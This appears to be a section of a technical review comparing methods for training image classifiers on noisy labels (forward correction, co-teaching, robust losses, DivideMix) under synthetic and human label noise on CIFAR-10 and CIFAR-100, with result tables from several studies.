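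Stopping training early recovers some of the accuracy lost to label noise. Toner and Storkey trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at 60% symmetric noise and got 37.2% accuracy from a full training run, but 63.7% when they stopped at the epoch that did best on clean validation images.

Even without memorisation, a limited dataset makes the most probable label hard to identify. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that a network's outputs resemble the mix of labels among similar training images. They compare the network to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among the training images most like a new image, and so fails when a wrong label happens to be the most common.

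If all the neighbours of a picture are truly cats and the labels have 45% circular noise, "cat" wins a vote among 25 neighbours only 69% of the time. With 101 neighbours it wins 84% of the time, and with 1,001 it almost always wins. Under 50% symmetric noise, "cat" wins more than 99% of the time with just 25 neighbours, because the wrong labels are split among nine classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Drory and colleagues, which used early stopping, accuracy held until close to 50% noise when each class's wrong labels all went to one other class. When they redrew labels from all ten classes, accuracy held until the share redrawn was close to 90%, which corresponds to 81% wrong labels.

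Ghosh and colleagues bound the effect of limited data under symmetric noise. If sampling error adds at most ε to a classifier's error on noisy labels, it adds at most ε/(1 − Kr/(K − 1)) to its error on clean labels. On CIFAR-10, this bound is 1.8ε at 40% noise and 9ε at 80%. The result assumes a model of limited capacity and enough data to keep ε small, so it gives no guarantee for a network that can memorise random labels.

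## How training methods score under each kind of noise

The ranking of training methods depends on how the label noise is generated. Han and colleagues compared seven methods on CIFAR-10, and the one that ranked first under 20% symmetric noise ranked last under 45% circular noise, where it scored below random guessing.

Only comparisons within one paper can show such changes reliably. Han and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and no protection against it, and reached 76.3% test accuracy. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) reports 89.2% for the same architecture, data and noise, also without protection. This gap is larger than the one between the best and worst of the seven methods at that setting. Han and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while Pickler and colleagues stopped after 63 and tuned their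 settings for each kind of noise.

### Loss correction

Patrini and colleagues proposed two ways to use the transition matrix during training. Suppose 40% of trucks get the label "automobile" and automobiles keep their labels. For some picture, a network outputs 0.9 for truck and 0.1 for automobile.

Forward correction converts these outputs into label probabilities before computing the loss. The label "truck" gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and "automobile" gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.46. If the stored label is "automobile", the cross-entropy is 0.78, compared with 2.30 without correction. The network can therefore stay confident that the picture shows a truck without a large penalty. In general, the loss is

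−log Σₖ p(ỹ | y = k) × pₖ,

where pₖ is the network's output for class k and ỹ is the stored label.

Backward correction multiplies the list of losses for all possible labels by the inverse of T and leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In this example, the loss for the label "automobile" stays at 2.30. The loss for "truck" becomes 1.67 times the ordinary "truck" loss minus 0.67 times the ordinary "automobile" loss, or −1.36. If the picture really is a truck, it has a 60% chance of being labeled "truck" and a 40% chance of being labeled "automobile", so the average corrected loss is 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

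Patrini and colleagues proved that this equality holds for any loss and any invertible matrix. For forward correction, they proved the weaker result that the best network on noisy labels is also the best on clean labels when the loss is cross-entropy or a similar one.

They tested both corrections on CIFAR-10 with a 14-layer ResNet:

| Method | Clean labels | Symmetric 20% | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 60% |
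|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *0%* | *20%* | *10%* | *30%* |
| Cross-entropy | 87.8 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Forward, true matrix | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 84.5 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 87.4 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 74.8 |
| Backward, true matrix | 87.6 | 81.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 87.7 | 80.4 | 83.8 | 66.7 |

Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the fall of cross-entropy to 57.6% is far larger. At a nominal 60% noise, most labels in five classes are wrong, so even an ideal network gets only the other five right. A 32-layer ResNet scored higher than the 14-layer one on clean labels, at 90.1%, but fell further at 60% noise, to 53.6%, presumably because it had learned the wrong majority labels more thoroughly.

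On CIFAR-100 the flips run in circles within groups of five classes, so they affect every class. The network here is a 44-layer ResNet:

| Method | Clean labels | Symmetric 20% | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *0%* | *20%* | *20%* | *60%* |
| Cross-entropy | 68.5 | 57.9 | 63.5 | 17.1 |
| Forward, true matrix | 68.8 | 64.0 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 68.1 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 15.9 |
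| Backward, true matrix | 68.5 | 55.1 | 53.8 | 36.8 |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 68.6 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 18.5 |

No class keeps a correct majority at 60%, and cross-entropy drops to 17.1%. Forward correction with the true matrix loses almost nothing.

The two 20% columns for CIFAR-100 have the same number of wrong labels, so they allow a fair comparison of symmetric and asymmetric noise. Symmetric noise lowers accuracy more. Cross-entropy loses 10.6 points under symmetric noise and 5.0 under asymmetric noise, and forward correction with the true matrix loses 4.8 and 0.7.

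Backward correction with the true matrix scores below cross-entropy at 20% noise on both datasets but well above it at 60%. Patrini and colleagues suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical trouble, or that the corrected loss is harder to minimise. For cats and dogs at 60% noise, for instance, the corrected loss for the label "cat" is three times the ordinary "dog" loss minus twice the ordinary "cat" loss.

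### Estimating the matrix

Outside an experiment, the researcher doesn't know the matrix T, so Patrini and colleagues estimate it by first training a network without correction. For each class, they find the image that this network gives the highest probability of having that class's label. They assume that the image certainly belongs to the class and copy the network's outputs for it into the matching row of T. Then they train again with correction. On most datasets, they use the image at the 97th percentile instead of the one with the highest probability, to guard against outliers.

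This rule can pick the wrong image once the noise passes 50%. If 60% of cats have the label "dog" and 60% of dogs have the label "cat", the images most likely to have the label "dog" are cats. The estimated matrix then swaps the two classes, and the corrected network classifies cats as dogs. One-way flips don't cause this problem on CIFAR-10. For example, when some trucks are labeled "automobile", automobiles are still more likely than trucks to have that label, and only trucks have the label "truck".

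An ideal network would therefore get cats and dogs wrong and the other eight classes right, scoring 80%. With an estimated matrix, the 14-layer network scored 74.8% and the 32-layer network scored 77.6%. Under circular noise on CIFAR-100, the rule gets every class wrong, and forward correction scored 15.9%.

This explanation may be incomplete, though. Patrini and colleagues print an estimated matrix for MNIST at 70% noise that has the swapped digits 5 and 6 the right way round. The rule as they describe it would not produce that result. They attribute the CIFAR-100 failure to heavy noise combined with only 500 images per class.

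### Failure with the true matrix

Feng and colleagues gave forward correction the true noise transition matrix and trained an 18-layer network for 800 epochs on both CIFAR datasets. Accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training early on, then fell until the two were about equal. This result counts against the assumption, made by many researchers, that a perfect matrix would make loss correction work.

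A network trained with the corrected loss can still memorise wrong labels, because the loss for a single image is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the class most likely to produce the stored label. Under 40% symmetric noise, a truck gets the label "truck" with probability 0.6, and a cat gets it with probability 0.044. For a cat with the stored label "truck", the corrected loss is therefore 0.51 if the network puts all its probability on "truck" and 3.11 if it puts it all on "cat".

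Feng and colleagues proved that corrected and uncorrected training end at about the same accuracy under symmetric noise. The proof assumes the extreme case where the network has memorised one noisy label for every possible image. It relies on each diagonal entry of T being the largest in its column. This is also true of circular and asymmetric noise below 50%, so corrected and uncorrected training should end at about the same accuracy there too.

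Training methods differ greatly in how strongly they pull the network towards that end point. Forward correction replaces the usual target (1 for the stored label and 0 elsewhere) with the probability of each true class given the stored label, which it computes from the noise transition matrix T and the network's current outputs.

For example, suppose 40% of the labels are noisy and a cat picture has a wrong label. The network outputs 0.90 for cat, 0.02 for the labelled class and 0.08 for the other classes combined.

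| Loss and stored label | Target for cat | Target for the labelled class |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, any wrong label | 0 | 1 |
| Forward correction, symmetric noise, "truck" | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Forward correction, circular noise, "deer" | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With the symmetric matrix, the wrong label still pushes the network away from "cat", but only a fifth as hard as before. With the circular matrix, the wrong label pushes the network further towards "cat", because the target for cat is higher than the current output. The label "deer" rules out every class except deer and cat, and the network already gives cat a higher probability than deer. Once the network has excluded the other eight classes, the label pulls it towards "deer" again, but very weakly.

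This difference may explain why forward correction lost 4.8 points under symmetric noise on CIFAR-100 but only 0.7 under asymmetric noise. Asymmetric noise also leaves just two possible true classes for each label. Patrini and colleagues trained much narrower networks for at most 150 epochs, which made the collapse that Feng and colleagues saw less likely.

Two further experiments support memorisation as the cause. When Feng and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen pre-trained network, forward correction kept its advantage, particularly at high noise rates. Such a classifier has too few adjustable weights to memorise much. As they increased the number of noisy labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, the accuracy of forward correction approached that of a network trained on a perfectly selected set of correct labels.

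### Small-loss selection

Another family of methods tries to leave out the wrong labels altogether. A network learns general patterns before it memorises errors, so early in training a high loss suggests a wrong label. *Co-teaching*, the method that Han and colleagues proposed, uses this clue with two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 images:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every image.
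2. Each network selects the images with the lowest losses.
3. Each network trains on the images that the other one selected.

At first the networks keep the whole batch. Over the first ten epochs, the share they drop rises to the noise rate, which the experimenter supplies. At 45% noise, each network then selects about 70 of the 128 images. The networks exchange their selections because a network that chose its own training images would reinforce its own mistakes.

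Han and colleagues averaged test accuracy over the last ten of 200 epochs and repeated each experiment five times. Their symmetric noise excludes the true class, so the actual noise rates equal the nominal ones. The version of MentorNet they tested also selects images with low losses but has only one classifier. Decoupling trains two networks on the images they disagree about.

| Method | CIFAR-10, circular 45% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, circular 45% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% |
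|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *45%* | *50%* | *20%* | *45%* | *50%* | *20%* |
| Cross-entropy | 49.5 | 48.9 | 76.3 | 32.0 | 25.2 | 47.6 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 6.6 | 59.8 | 84.6 | 1.6 | 41.0 | 61.9 |
| Decoupling | 48.8 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 44.5 |
| MentorNet | 58.1 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 31.6 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| *Co-teaching* | 72.6 | 74.0 | 82.3 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 54.2 |

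Only forward correction goes from first place to last, and it does so on both datasets. It scored 6.6% on CIFAR-10, which means that the network had systematically learned the wrong classes. On MNIST, it scored 0.24% under 45% circular noise. An estimated matrix that shifts the classes by one place would have this effect. Han and colleagues also conclude that the method depends heavily on estimating the matrix correctly.

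*Co-teaching* beats cross-entropy by 23 points under circular noise on CIFAR-10, nearly as much as under 50% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, its lead is 16 points under 50% symmetric noise but less than 3 under circular noise, where MentorNet does no better than cross-entropy.

Consistent errors can pass the filter because their losses are low. Once a network has learned the label probabilities on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, a clear picture has a loss of 0.69 with the correct label and 2.89 with a wrong one. With 45% circular noise, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. Losses can easily differ by 0.2 just because some pictures are harder than others. CIFAR-100 pictures are harder to classify and their losses probably vary more, which would explain why selection helps so little there. The filter has to remove most of the wrong labels before the network learns the pattern in the errors.

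The second network in *Co-teaching* matters most under circular noise, where the method beats MentorNet on CIFAR-10 by 14.5 points. The margin is 2.9 points under 50% symmetric noise and 1.6 under 20%. A plausible reason is that a single classifier that fails to filter out some cats labelled "deer" will learn that pattern and then accept more of them. Random errors have no such pattern, so the classifier would have to memorize individual images.

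*Co-teaching* keeps many mislabeled images even when it drops as many images as there are wrong labels. On MNIST with 45% circular noise, Han and colleagues raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.9% by dropping about 56% of images instead of 45%.

### Counting the wrong labels that a filter misses

Pickler and colleagues directly measured how well a filter detects wrong labels, which test accuracy reflects only indirectly. They trained an ordinary network on noisy labels, gave every training image a suspicion score and flagged as many images as there were wrong labels. The miss rate is the share of wrong labels left unflagged.

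With 20% noise, CIFAR has 10,000 wrong labels and the method flags 10,000 images, so for every wrong label it misses, it flags a correct one. Random flagging would miss 80% of the wrong labels at 20% noise and 50% at 50% noise.

The table gives miss rates in per cent, so lower is better:

| Suspicion score | CIFAR-10, circular 20% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | CIFAR-100, circular 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% |
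|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *20%* | *20%* | *50%* | *20%* | *20%* | *50%* |
| Loss at the last epoch | 13.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 49.3 | 12.6 | 9.6 |
| Average loss over all epochs | 15.6 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 47.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Share of epochs in which the prediction differed from the label | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Margin, from outputs averaged over epochs | 6.1 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 8.8 |

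The last-epoch loss corresponds to the criterion in *Co-teaching*. On CIFAR-100, it misses about 4,900 of the 10,000 wrong labels under circular noise but about 1,300 under symmetric noise.

The margin is the network's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. Suppose that, under 20% circular noise, a network outputs 0.8 for the true class of a clear picture and 0.2 for the next class. If the stored label is the next class, the loss is 1.61. The loss is also 1.61 for a confusing picture with the correct label if the network outputs 0.2 for the labelled class and 0.1 for each of eight others. The margin separates the two pictures because it is well below zero for the first and above zero for the second.

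Under symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, the same network would give each wrong label a probability of about 0.002, for a loss of 6.2. This is clearly higher than the loss on the confusing picture, so the loss works almost as well as the margin.

The best choice of score depends on the kind of noise. On CIFAR-100, the average loss beats counting disagreements under symmetric noise, by 9.8% to 12.5%, but under circular noise it misses more than two and a half times as many wrong labels as counting disagreements does. Pickler and colleagues recommend the margin with averaged outputs as a default because it was close to the best on every dataset they tried.

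The paper also tests a common precaution against memorisation, scoring each image with a network that never trained on it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the miss rate for the last-epoch margin from 11.7% to 29.1% under circular noise, but only from 9.4% to 10.9% under 20% symmetric noise. The paper suggests that the miss rate rose because each network had less training data or because scores from separate networks were not comparable, but neither reason explains why the increase was so much larger under circular noise.

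Wrong labels are much harder to find and clean up under circular noise than under symmetric noise, but the networks in this benchmark scored higher under circular noise. With 20% noise, they reached a test accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 90.0% under circular noise and 89.2% under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 68.8% and 63.7%. Some of the difference may come from the separate tuning for each setting.

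### Robust losses

A robust loss needs neither a transition matrix nor a noise rate. It changes how strongly each label influences training, on the assumption that the true label remains the most probable one. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compare many such losses on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. This is a selection:

| Loss | Clean labels | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 20% | Asymmetric 40% |
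|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *0%* | *20%* | *40%* | *80%* | *10%* | *20%* |
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 74.8 | 58.1 | 19.2 | 83.2 | 73.6 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.3 | 87.3 | 82.3 | 26.3 | 85.6 | 72.8 |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 75.2 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Normalised plus reverse cross-entropy | 91.0 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 54.3 | 88.3 | 78.0 |
| Active negative loss | 91.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 89.1 | 77.9 |

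The actual rates for asymmetric noise assume the usual five flips, so the "symmetric 20%" and "asymmetric 40%" columns have the same number of wrong labels. Cross-entropy scores almost the same in both, 74.8% and 73.6%, but the robust losses score much lower under asymmetric noise. Generalised cross-entropy scores 12 points above cross-entropy under symmetric noise and about one point below it under asymmetric noise. As under circular noise, it cannot discount the errors, because the model still gives the label "automobile" a fairly high probability on a truck. Active negative loss, which combines two losses to make training easier, beats cross-entropy by 15 points under symmetric noise but only 4 under asymmetric noise.

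Normalised cross-entropy divides the loss for the stored label by the sum of the losses for all ten labels. The normalised losses for the ten labels always add up to 1, so it is a symmetric loss and has the theoretical guarantee for symmetric noise. It is also hard to train and reaches only 75.2% accuracy on clean labels. At 80% symmetric noise it scores more than twice as high as cross-entropy, but at 40% asymmetric noise it scores eight points lower.

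Adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the label and the network's output, corrects most of the poor fit. The combination beats cross-entropy in every column. The order of the leading losses still changes slightly with the type of noise. Active negative loss beats the combination at every symmetric rate, but at 40% asymmetric noise the difference between them is within the spread between runs.

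### Replacing labels with predictions

Small-loss selection discards high-loss images, which at 80% noise make up most of the training set. *DivideMix* keeps these images but replaces their labels with the networks' own predictions. After each epoch, it fits two bell curves to the losses to separate the high-loss images from the rest. Like *Co-teaching*, it uses two networks, and each divides the data for the other.

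The method works only if the losses form two separate groups and the predictions are more accurate than the labels they replace. Later versions are designed to make the division more reliable. In *GAMR*, for example, Peng and colleagues trust a label only if its image has been in the low-loss group for several epochs in a row, and they start training with generalised cross-entropy instead of ordinary cross-entropy.

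Feng and colleagues list *DivideMix* alongside several other methods on CIFAR-10. PENCIL adjusts the stored labels during training, just as it adjusts the network's weights. The loss mixture model, like *DivideMix*, fits two curves to the losses, but it uses them to decide how much to trust each label. The team's own two methods, in the last two rows, combine forward correction with a pre-trained network and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. One keeps the pre-trained network frozen, and the other continues to train it.

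| Method | Symmetric 20% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 80% | Symmetric 90% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *18%* | *45%* | *72%* | *81%* | *20%* |
| Cross-entropy | 86.8 | 79.4 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 85.0 |
| Forward correction | 86.8 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 42.9 | 87.2 |
| PENCIL | 92.4 | 89.1 | 77.5 | 58.9 | 88.5 |
| Loss mixture model | 94.0 | 92.0 | 86.8 | 69.1 | 87.4 |
| *DivideMix* | 96.1 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 76.0 | 93.4 |
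| Forward correction, frozen network | 88.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 80.2 |
| Forward correction, trainable network | 95.6 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 68.5 | 93.1 |

The actual rates assume that the generator redraws labels from all ten classes and uses the full list of five asymmetric flips. Feng and colleagues describe symmetric noise as flips to "the other classes", but a score of 82.5% at a nominal noise rate of 90% would be impossible if the true class were excluded. The older methods' scores probably come from earlier publications, so it is safer to compare the recipes along one row than to compare methods down a column.

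For cross-entropy, the number of wrong labels matters more than the type of noise. It scores 86.8% under symmetric noise with 18% wrong labels and 85.0% under asymmetric noise with 20%. By contrast, errors between similar classes lower the accuracy of *DivideMix* far more than random errors do. It scores 93.4% under asymmetric noise, about the same as under symmetric noise with 72% wrong labels, but this is still the highest score in the asymmetric column.

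The loss mixture model scores higher than PENCIL at every symmetric noise rate, by 9 points at 80%, but slightly lower under asymmetric noise. This fits the pattern in the detection benchmark, because the mixture model relies on the gap in loss between correctly labeled and mislabeled examples, which tends to shrink when the errors are between similar classes.

The frozen network shows the largest reversal. It has the highest score at 90% symmetric noise and the lowest under asymmetric noise, almost 5 points below even cross-entropy. Training only the last layer leaves little capacity for memorising random errors, so accuracy falls by less than 6 points between 20% and 90% symmetric noise. But that layer can use only the pre-trained features, which may not separate cats from dogs or trucks from automobiles well enough when the noisy labels mix up the same classes. Training the whole network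 raises the asymmetric score to 93.1% but lowers the score at 90% symmetric noise to 68.5%.

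## How the recipes differ from human labelling mistakes

On CIFAR-10, human labelling mistakes look like a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise, but they also depend on the individual picture, which none of the three recipes allows for. Most of the evidence comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022), in which Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid people to relabel every training image in both CIFAR datasets, producing the label sets CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

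### How people labelled the images

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For CIFAR-10N, they labelled images in batches of ten, with a two-minute limit and a payment of $0.03 per batch. Those who did more than most received a bonus. Three workers labelled each image, and 747 people took part. Wei and colleagues blocked workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but never used the true labels to accept or reject work.

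They built five sets of training labels from the answers:

| Label set | Label used for each image | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1, 2 and 3 | The first, second or third worker's answer | 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% |
| Aggregate | The majority answer, or a random one if all three differ | 9.0% |
| Worst | A wrong answer if any worker gave one | 40.2% |

People made every mistake in the Worst set, but no labelling project would choose labels this way, because it requires knowing the truth.

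Each image in CIFAR-100N has a label from one worker, who chose one of 20 superclasses and then one of the four to six classes inside it. These superclasses differ slightly from the official ones. Workers chose the wrong class for 40.2% of images and the wrong superclass for 25.6%.

These rates depend heavily on working conditions. An earlier project, CIFAR-10H, collected about 50 labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, set no time limit and removed participants who did badly on easy images. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 5% of its labels are wrong, less than a third of the rate for a single CIFAR-10N worker.

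### The human transition matrix beside the recipes

The table summarises the transition matrices that Wei and colleagues measured. The last two columns list the wrong label each recipe assigns, with the share of images that people gave this label in the Worst set.

| True class | Wrong, Random 1 | Wrong, Worst | Commonest wrong labels, Worst | Asymmetric flip | Circular flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
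| airplane | 15% | 35% | ship 8%, automobile 7%, bird 7% | none | automobile (7%) |
| automobile | 15% | 41% | truck 25% | none | bird (2%) |
| bird | 16% | 37% | airplane 6%, deer 6% | airplane (6%) | cat (5%) |
| cat | 26% | 51% | dog 21%, bird 8% | dog (21%) | deer (4%) |
| deer | 24% | 51% | horse 15%, dog 11% | horse (15%) | dog (11%) |
| dog | 18% | 42% | cat 18% | cat (18%) | frog (3%) |
| frog | 17% | 41% | bird 8%, cat 8% | none | horse (3%) |
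| horse | 10% | 28% | dog 6%, deer 5% | none | ship (2%) |
| ship | 12% | 32% | airplane 8%, automobile 7% | none | truck (5%) |
| truck | 19% | 45% | automobile 28% | automobile (28%) | airplane (4%) |

Four of the five asymmetric flips that Patrini and colleagues chose are among the five most common human errors. The fifth, bird to airplane, is rare and slightly less common than airplane to bird. The biggest omission is automobile to truck, the second most common human error. The recipe also leaves out deer to dog and the confusion between airplanes and ships.

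Only one of the three one-way flips, deer to horse, has much support in the data. In the Worst set, people labelled 15% of deer as horses but only 5% of horses as deer. They mistook trucks and automobiles for each other at similar rates, 28% and 25%. A one-way flip at 40% therefore distorts the boundary between trucks and automobiles far more than people do.

The five asymmetric flips account for only about 22% of the wrong labels in the Worst set and 24% in Random 1. People also mislabelled the five classes whose labels the recipe leaves unchanged. In the Worst set, the average error rate was 35% for these classes and 45% for the five that the recipe corrupts.

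Circular noise has almost no connection with human errors on CIFAR-10. Its ten flips make up 11% of the wrong human labels in both sets. Symmetric noise would produce the same share, since ten of the 90 possible flips are circular.

Symmetric noise doesn't reproduce the most common human confusions, but it approximates the many less common ones. At a 40% noise rate, it gives each wrong label a probability of 4.4%. In the Worst set, 71 of the 90 possible flips have a rate of 5% or less, and these account for almost half of the errors. Wei and colleagues therefore describe the matrix of human label noise as a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise.

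The Worst set is much closer to symmetric noise than to circular noise in how much information it destroys. Its matrix leaves about 1.3 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the true class, compared with 1.1 for symmetric noise and 2.4 for circular noise, both at 40%. The true label is also well ahead of the most common wrong label in every class. The smallest gap is 27 percentage points, for trucks (55% against 28%), whereas circular noise at 40% leaves a gap of 20 points in every class.

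People also use some labels more than others. In the Worst set, "automobile" appears about 6,050 times and "deer" about 4,050 times. Asymmetric noise at 40% produces a larger imbalance, with label counts from 3,000 to 7,000.

### Mistakes among 100 classes

The usual asymmetric recipe for CIFAR-100 keeps every error inside a superclass. In CIFAR-100N, nearly two thirds of the wrong labels are outside the true superclass. For example, people often labelled dolphins as sharks, an error the recipe never produces. They also confused foxes with wolves, and swapped the labels "snake" and "worm" on about 20% of those images. The labelling procedure may have added to these errors, because a worker who chose the wrong superclass had to go back to reach the right class.

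In most classes, the wrong labels still come mainly from fewer than four other classes. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common human label is wrong. A network that learned those label frequencies perfectly would misclassify typical images of these three classes. At a 40% noise rate, none of the three recipes would cause this except by chance in small classes.

Some of the "wrong" labels are defensible. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labelled "flatfish", but many workers chose "man". Workers used "man" more than 750 times, although it is the official label of only 500 training images. A recipe that replaces a correct label with an incorrect one cannot reproduce cases where both labels are reasonable.

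### Testing whether the class alone determines the errors

A transition matrix can describe average human errors even if they are not class-conditional. Wei and colleagues tested whether they are on CIFAR-10N, as follows:

1. They trained ResNet-34 on the clean labels and used its last internal layer to represent each image as a list of numbers.
2. They divided the images of each true class into five clusters of similar images, 50 clusters in all.
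3. For each cluster, they calculated how often people gave each label.
4. They generated synthetic labels from the overall human transition matrix and calculated the same frequencies.
5. They measured the squared distance between the human and synthetic frequencies in each cluster.
6. For comparison, they measured the distance between two sets of synthetic frequencies, using clusters that differed slightly because of random changes to the images.
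7. They repeated the procedure ten times and compared the two groups of distances with a t-test.

If labelling errors depended only on the class, the human labels would differ from the synthetic ones about as much as the synthetic ones differ from each other. The human labels differed much more than that (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶). When each class was tested separately, the difference was significant for nine of the ten classes, all except automobile.

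The exact p-value means little, because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels and are not independent. Agreement between workers gives a better idea of how strongly the errors depend on the image, which the p-value doesn't measure. All three workers gave the same answer for 60.27% of the images, and all three were correct for 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong label for about 0.48%, or 240 images. If each worker's errors followed the Random 1 matrix independently, this would happen for only about 32 images. Some of the 240 may be mistakes in the official labels, but those mistakes are also specific to particular images rather than to a class.

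On CIFAR-100N, the overall test was also significant, but tests on individual classes were significant for only about half of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that human errors may be class-conditional in the remaining classes. However, each class's 500 images were split into five clusters of only about 100 each, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

Human noise also depends on who labels the images. The ten batches of CIFAR-10N are random samples of the same dataset, yet the error rate in the Random 2 labels ranges from 12.9% to 28.2% across batches. Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers submitted careless answers for the worst batch.

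### Why networks memorise human errors more easily

Human errors often follow a visual pattern, unlike random errors. If people label a cat "dog" because its face looks like a dog's, the features the network has learned from real dogs already support the wrong label.

Wei and colleagues trained ResNet-34 on human labels and on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix. They counted an image as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 95%. The network memorised images more readily with the human labels. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

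This makes human errors harder to detect afterwards. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-10 until it predicted almost all of its wrong labels. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% would be chance:

| Labels | Wrong labels | After 2 epochs | After 40 epochs |
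|---|---|---|---|
| Human, Random 1 | 17% | 99.3% | 84.2% |
| Symmetric | 20% | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| Human, Worst | 40% | 98.0% | 75.7% |
| Symmetric | 60% | 99.2% | 75.7% |

Early in training, the loss separates both human and synthetic label errors from correct labels almost perfectly. By the end of training, errors in the human-labelled set with 40% wrong labels are as hard to find as errors in a set with 60% symmetric noise.

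Li and colleagues also propose their own score, based on which parts of the network each image would change in further training. It ranks wrong labels above right ones in 99.2% of pairs under asymmetric noise with 20% wrong labels, but in 97.2% of pairs for the human labels in Random 1, even though fewer of those are wrong. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of labels wrong in both cases, it does so in 93.5% of pairs for flips within superclasses and 91.2% for human labels. The method has the most trouble finding plausible errors. On CIFAR-100N, it found 28% of the wrong labels that fell within the image's true superclass and 54% of those that fell outside it.

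### Accuracy on human and synthetic labels

To see whether the dependence on individual images affects accuracy, Wei and colleagues trained the same methods on human labels and on synthetic labels drawn from the measured human matrix. The two versions have the same noise rate and the same average confusions between classes. In each pair below, the human score comes first:

| Method | CIFAR-10, Random 1 | CIFAR-10, Worst | CIFAR-100N |
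|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *17%* | *40%* | *40%* |
| Cross-entropy | 85.0 / 91.0 | 77.7 / 86.7 | 55.5 / 56.7 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 / 91.7 | 79.8 / 86.9 | 57.0 / 56.9 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.6 / 91.4 | 80.7 / 87.1 | 56.7 / 57.2 |
| *Co-teaching* | 90.3 / 91.0 | 83.8 / 85.7 | 60.4 / 59.6 |
| *ELR+* | 94.4 / 94.8 | 91.1 / 87.4 | 66.7 / 68.5 |
| *DivideMix* | 95.2 / 95.6 | 92.6 / 93.6 | 71.1 / 71.8 |

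Cross-entropy scores nine points lower on the Worst labels than on their synthetic copy, while DivideMix scores only one point lower. ELR+ does better on the human labels, although its synthetic score varied widely between runs. Most differences nearly disappear on CIFAR-100, so human labels are not always harder than synthetic ones.

The standard recipes give a different picture, because their matrices don't match the human one. Hu and Ma trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise:

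| Loss | Symmetric 20% | Asymmetric 40% | Human, Random 1 | Symmetric 40% | Instance-dependent 40% | Human, Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Actual noise rate* | *20%* | *20%* | *17%* | *40%* | *40%* | *40%* |
| Cross-entropy | 74.8 | 73.6 | 78.8 | 58.1 | 57.9 | 61.8 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.3 | 72.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Normalised plus reverse cross-entropy | 89.0 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
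| Active negative loss | 89.9 | 77.9 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 80.3 |

When 40% of the training labels are wrong, the three robust losses score six to seven points lower with human mistakes than with symmetric noise. Cross-entropy scores almost four points higher with human mistakes, perhaps because memorising a wrong label on an unusual picture does little harm to how the model classifies ordinary ones.

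Asymmetric noise is too harsh a substitute for one worker's labels. All four losses score 5 to 13 points higher on those labels (Random 1) than on asymmetric noise, and the small difference in noise rate can't explain so large a gap. With 40% asymmetric noise, the true label of an affected class leads the most common wrong label by 20 points. In Random 1, the smallest lead is 63 points, for cats.

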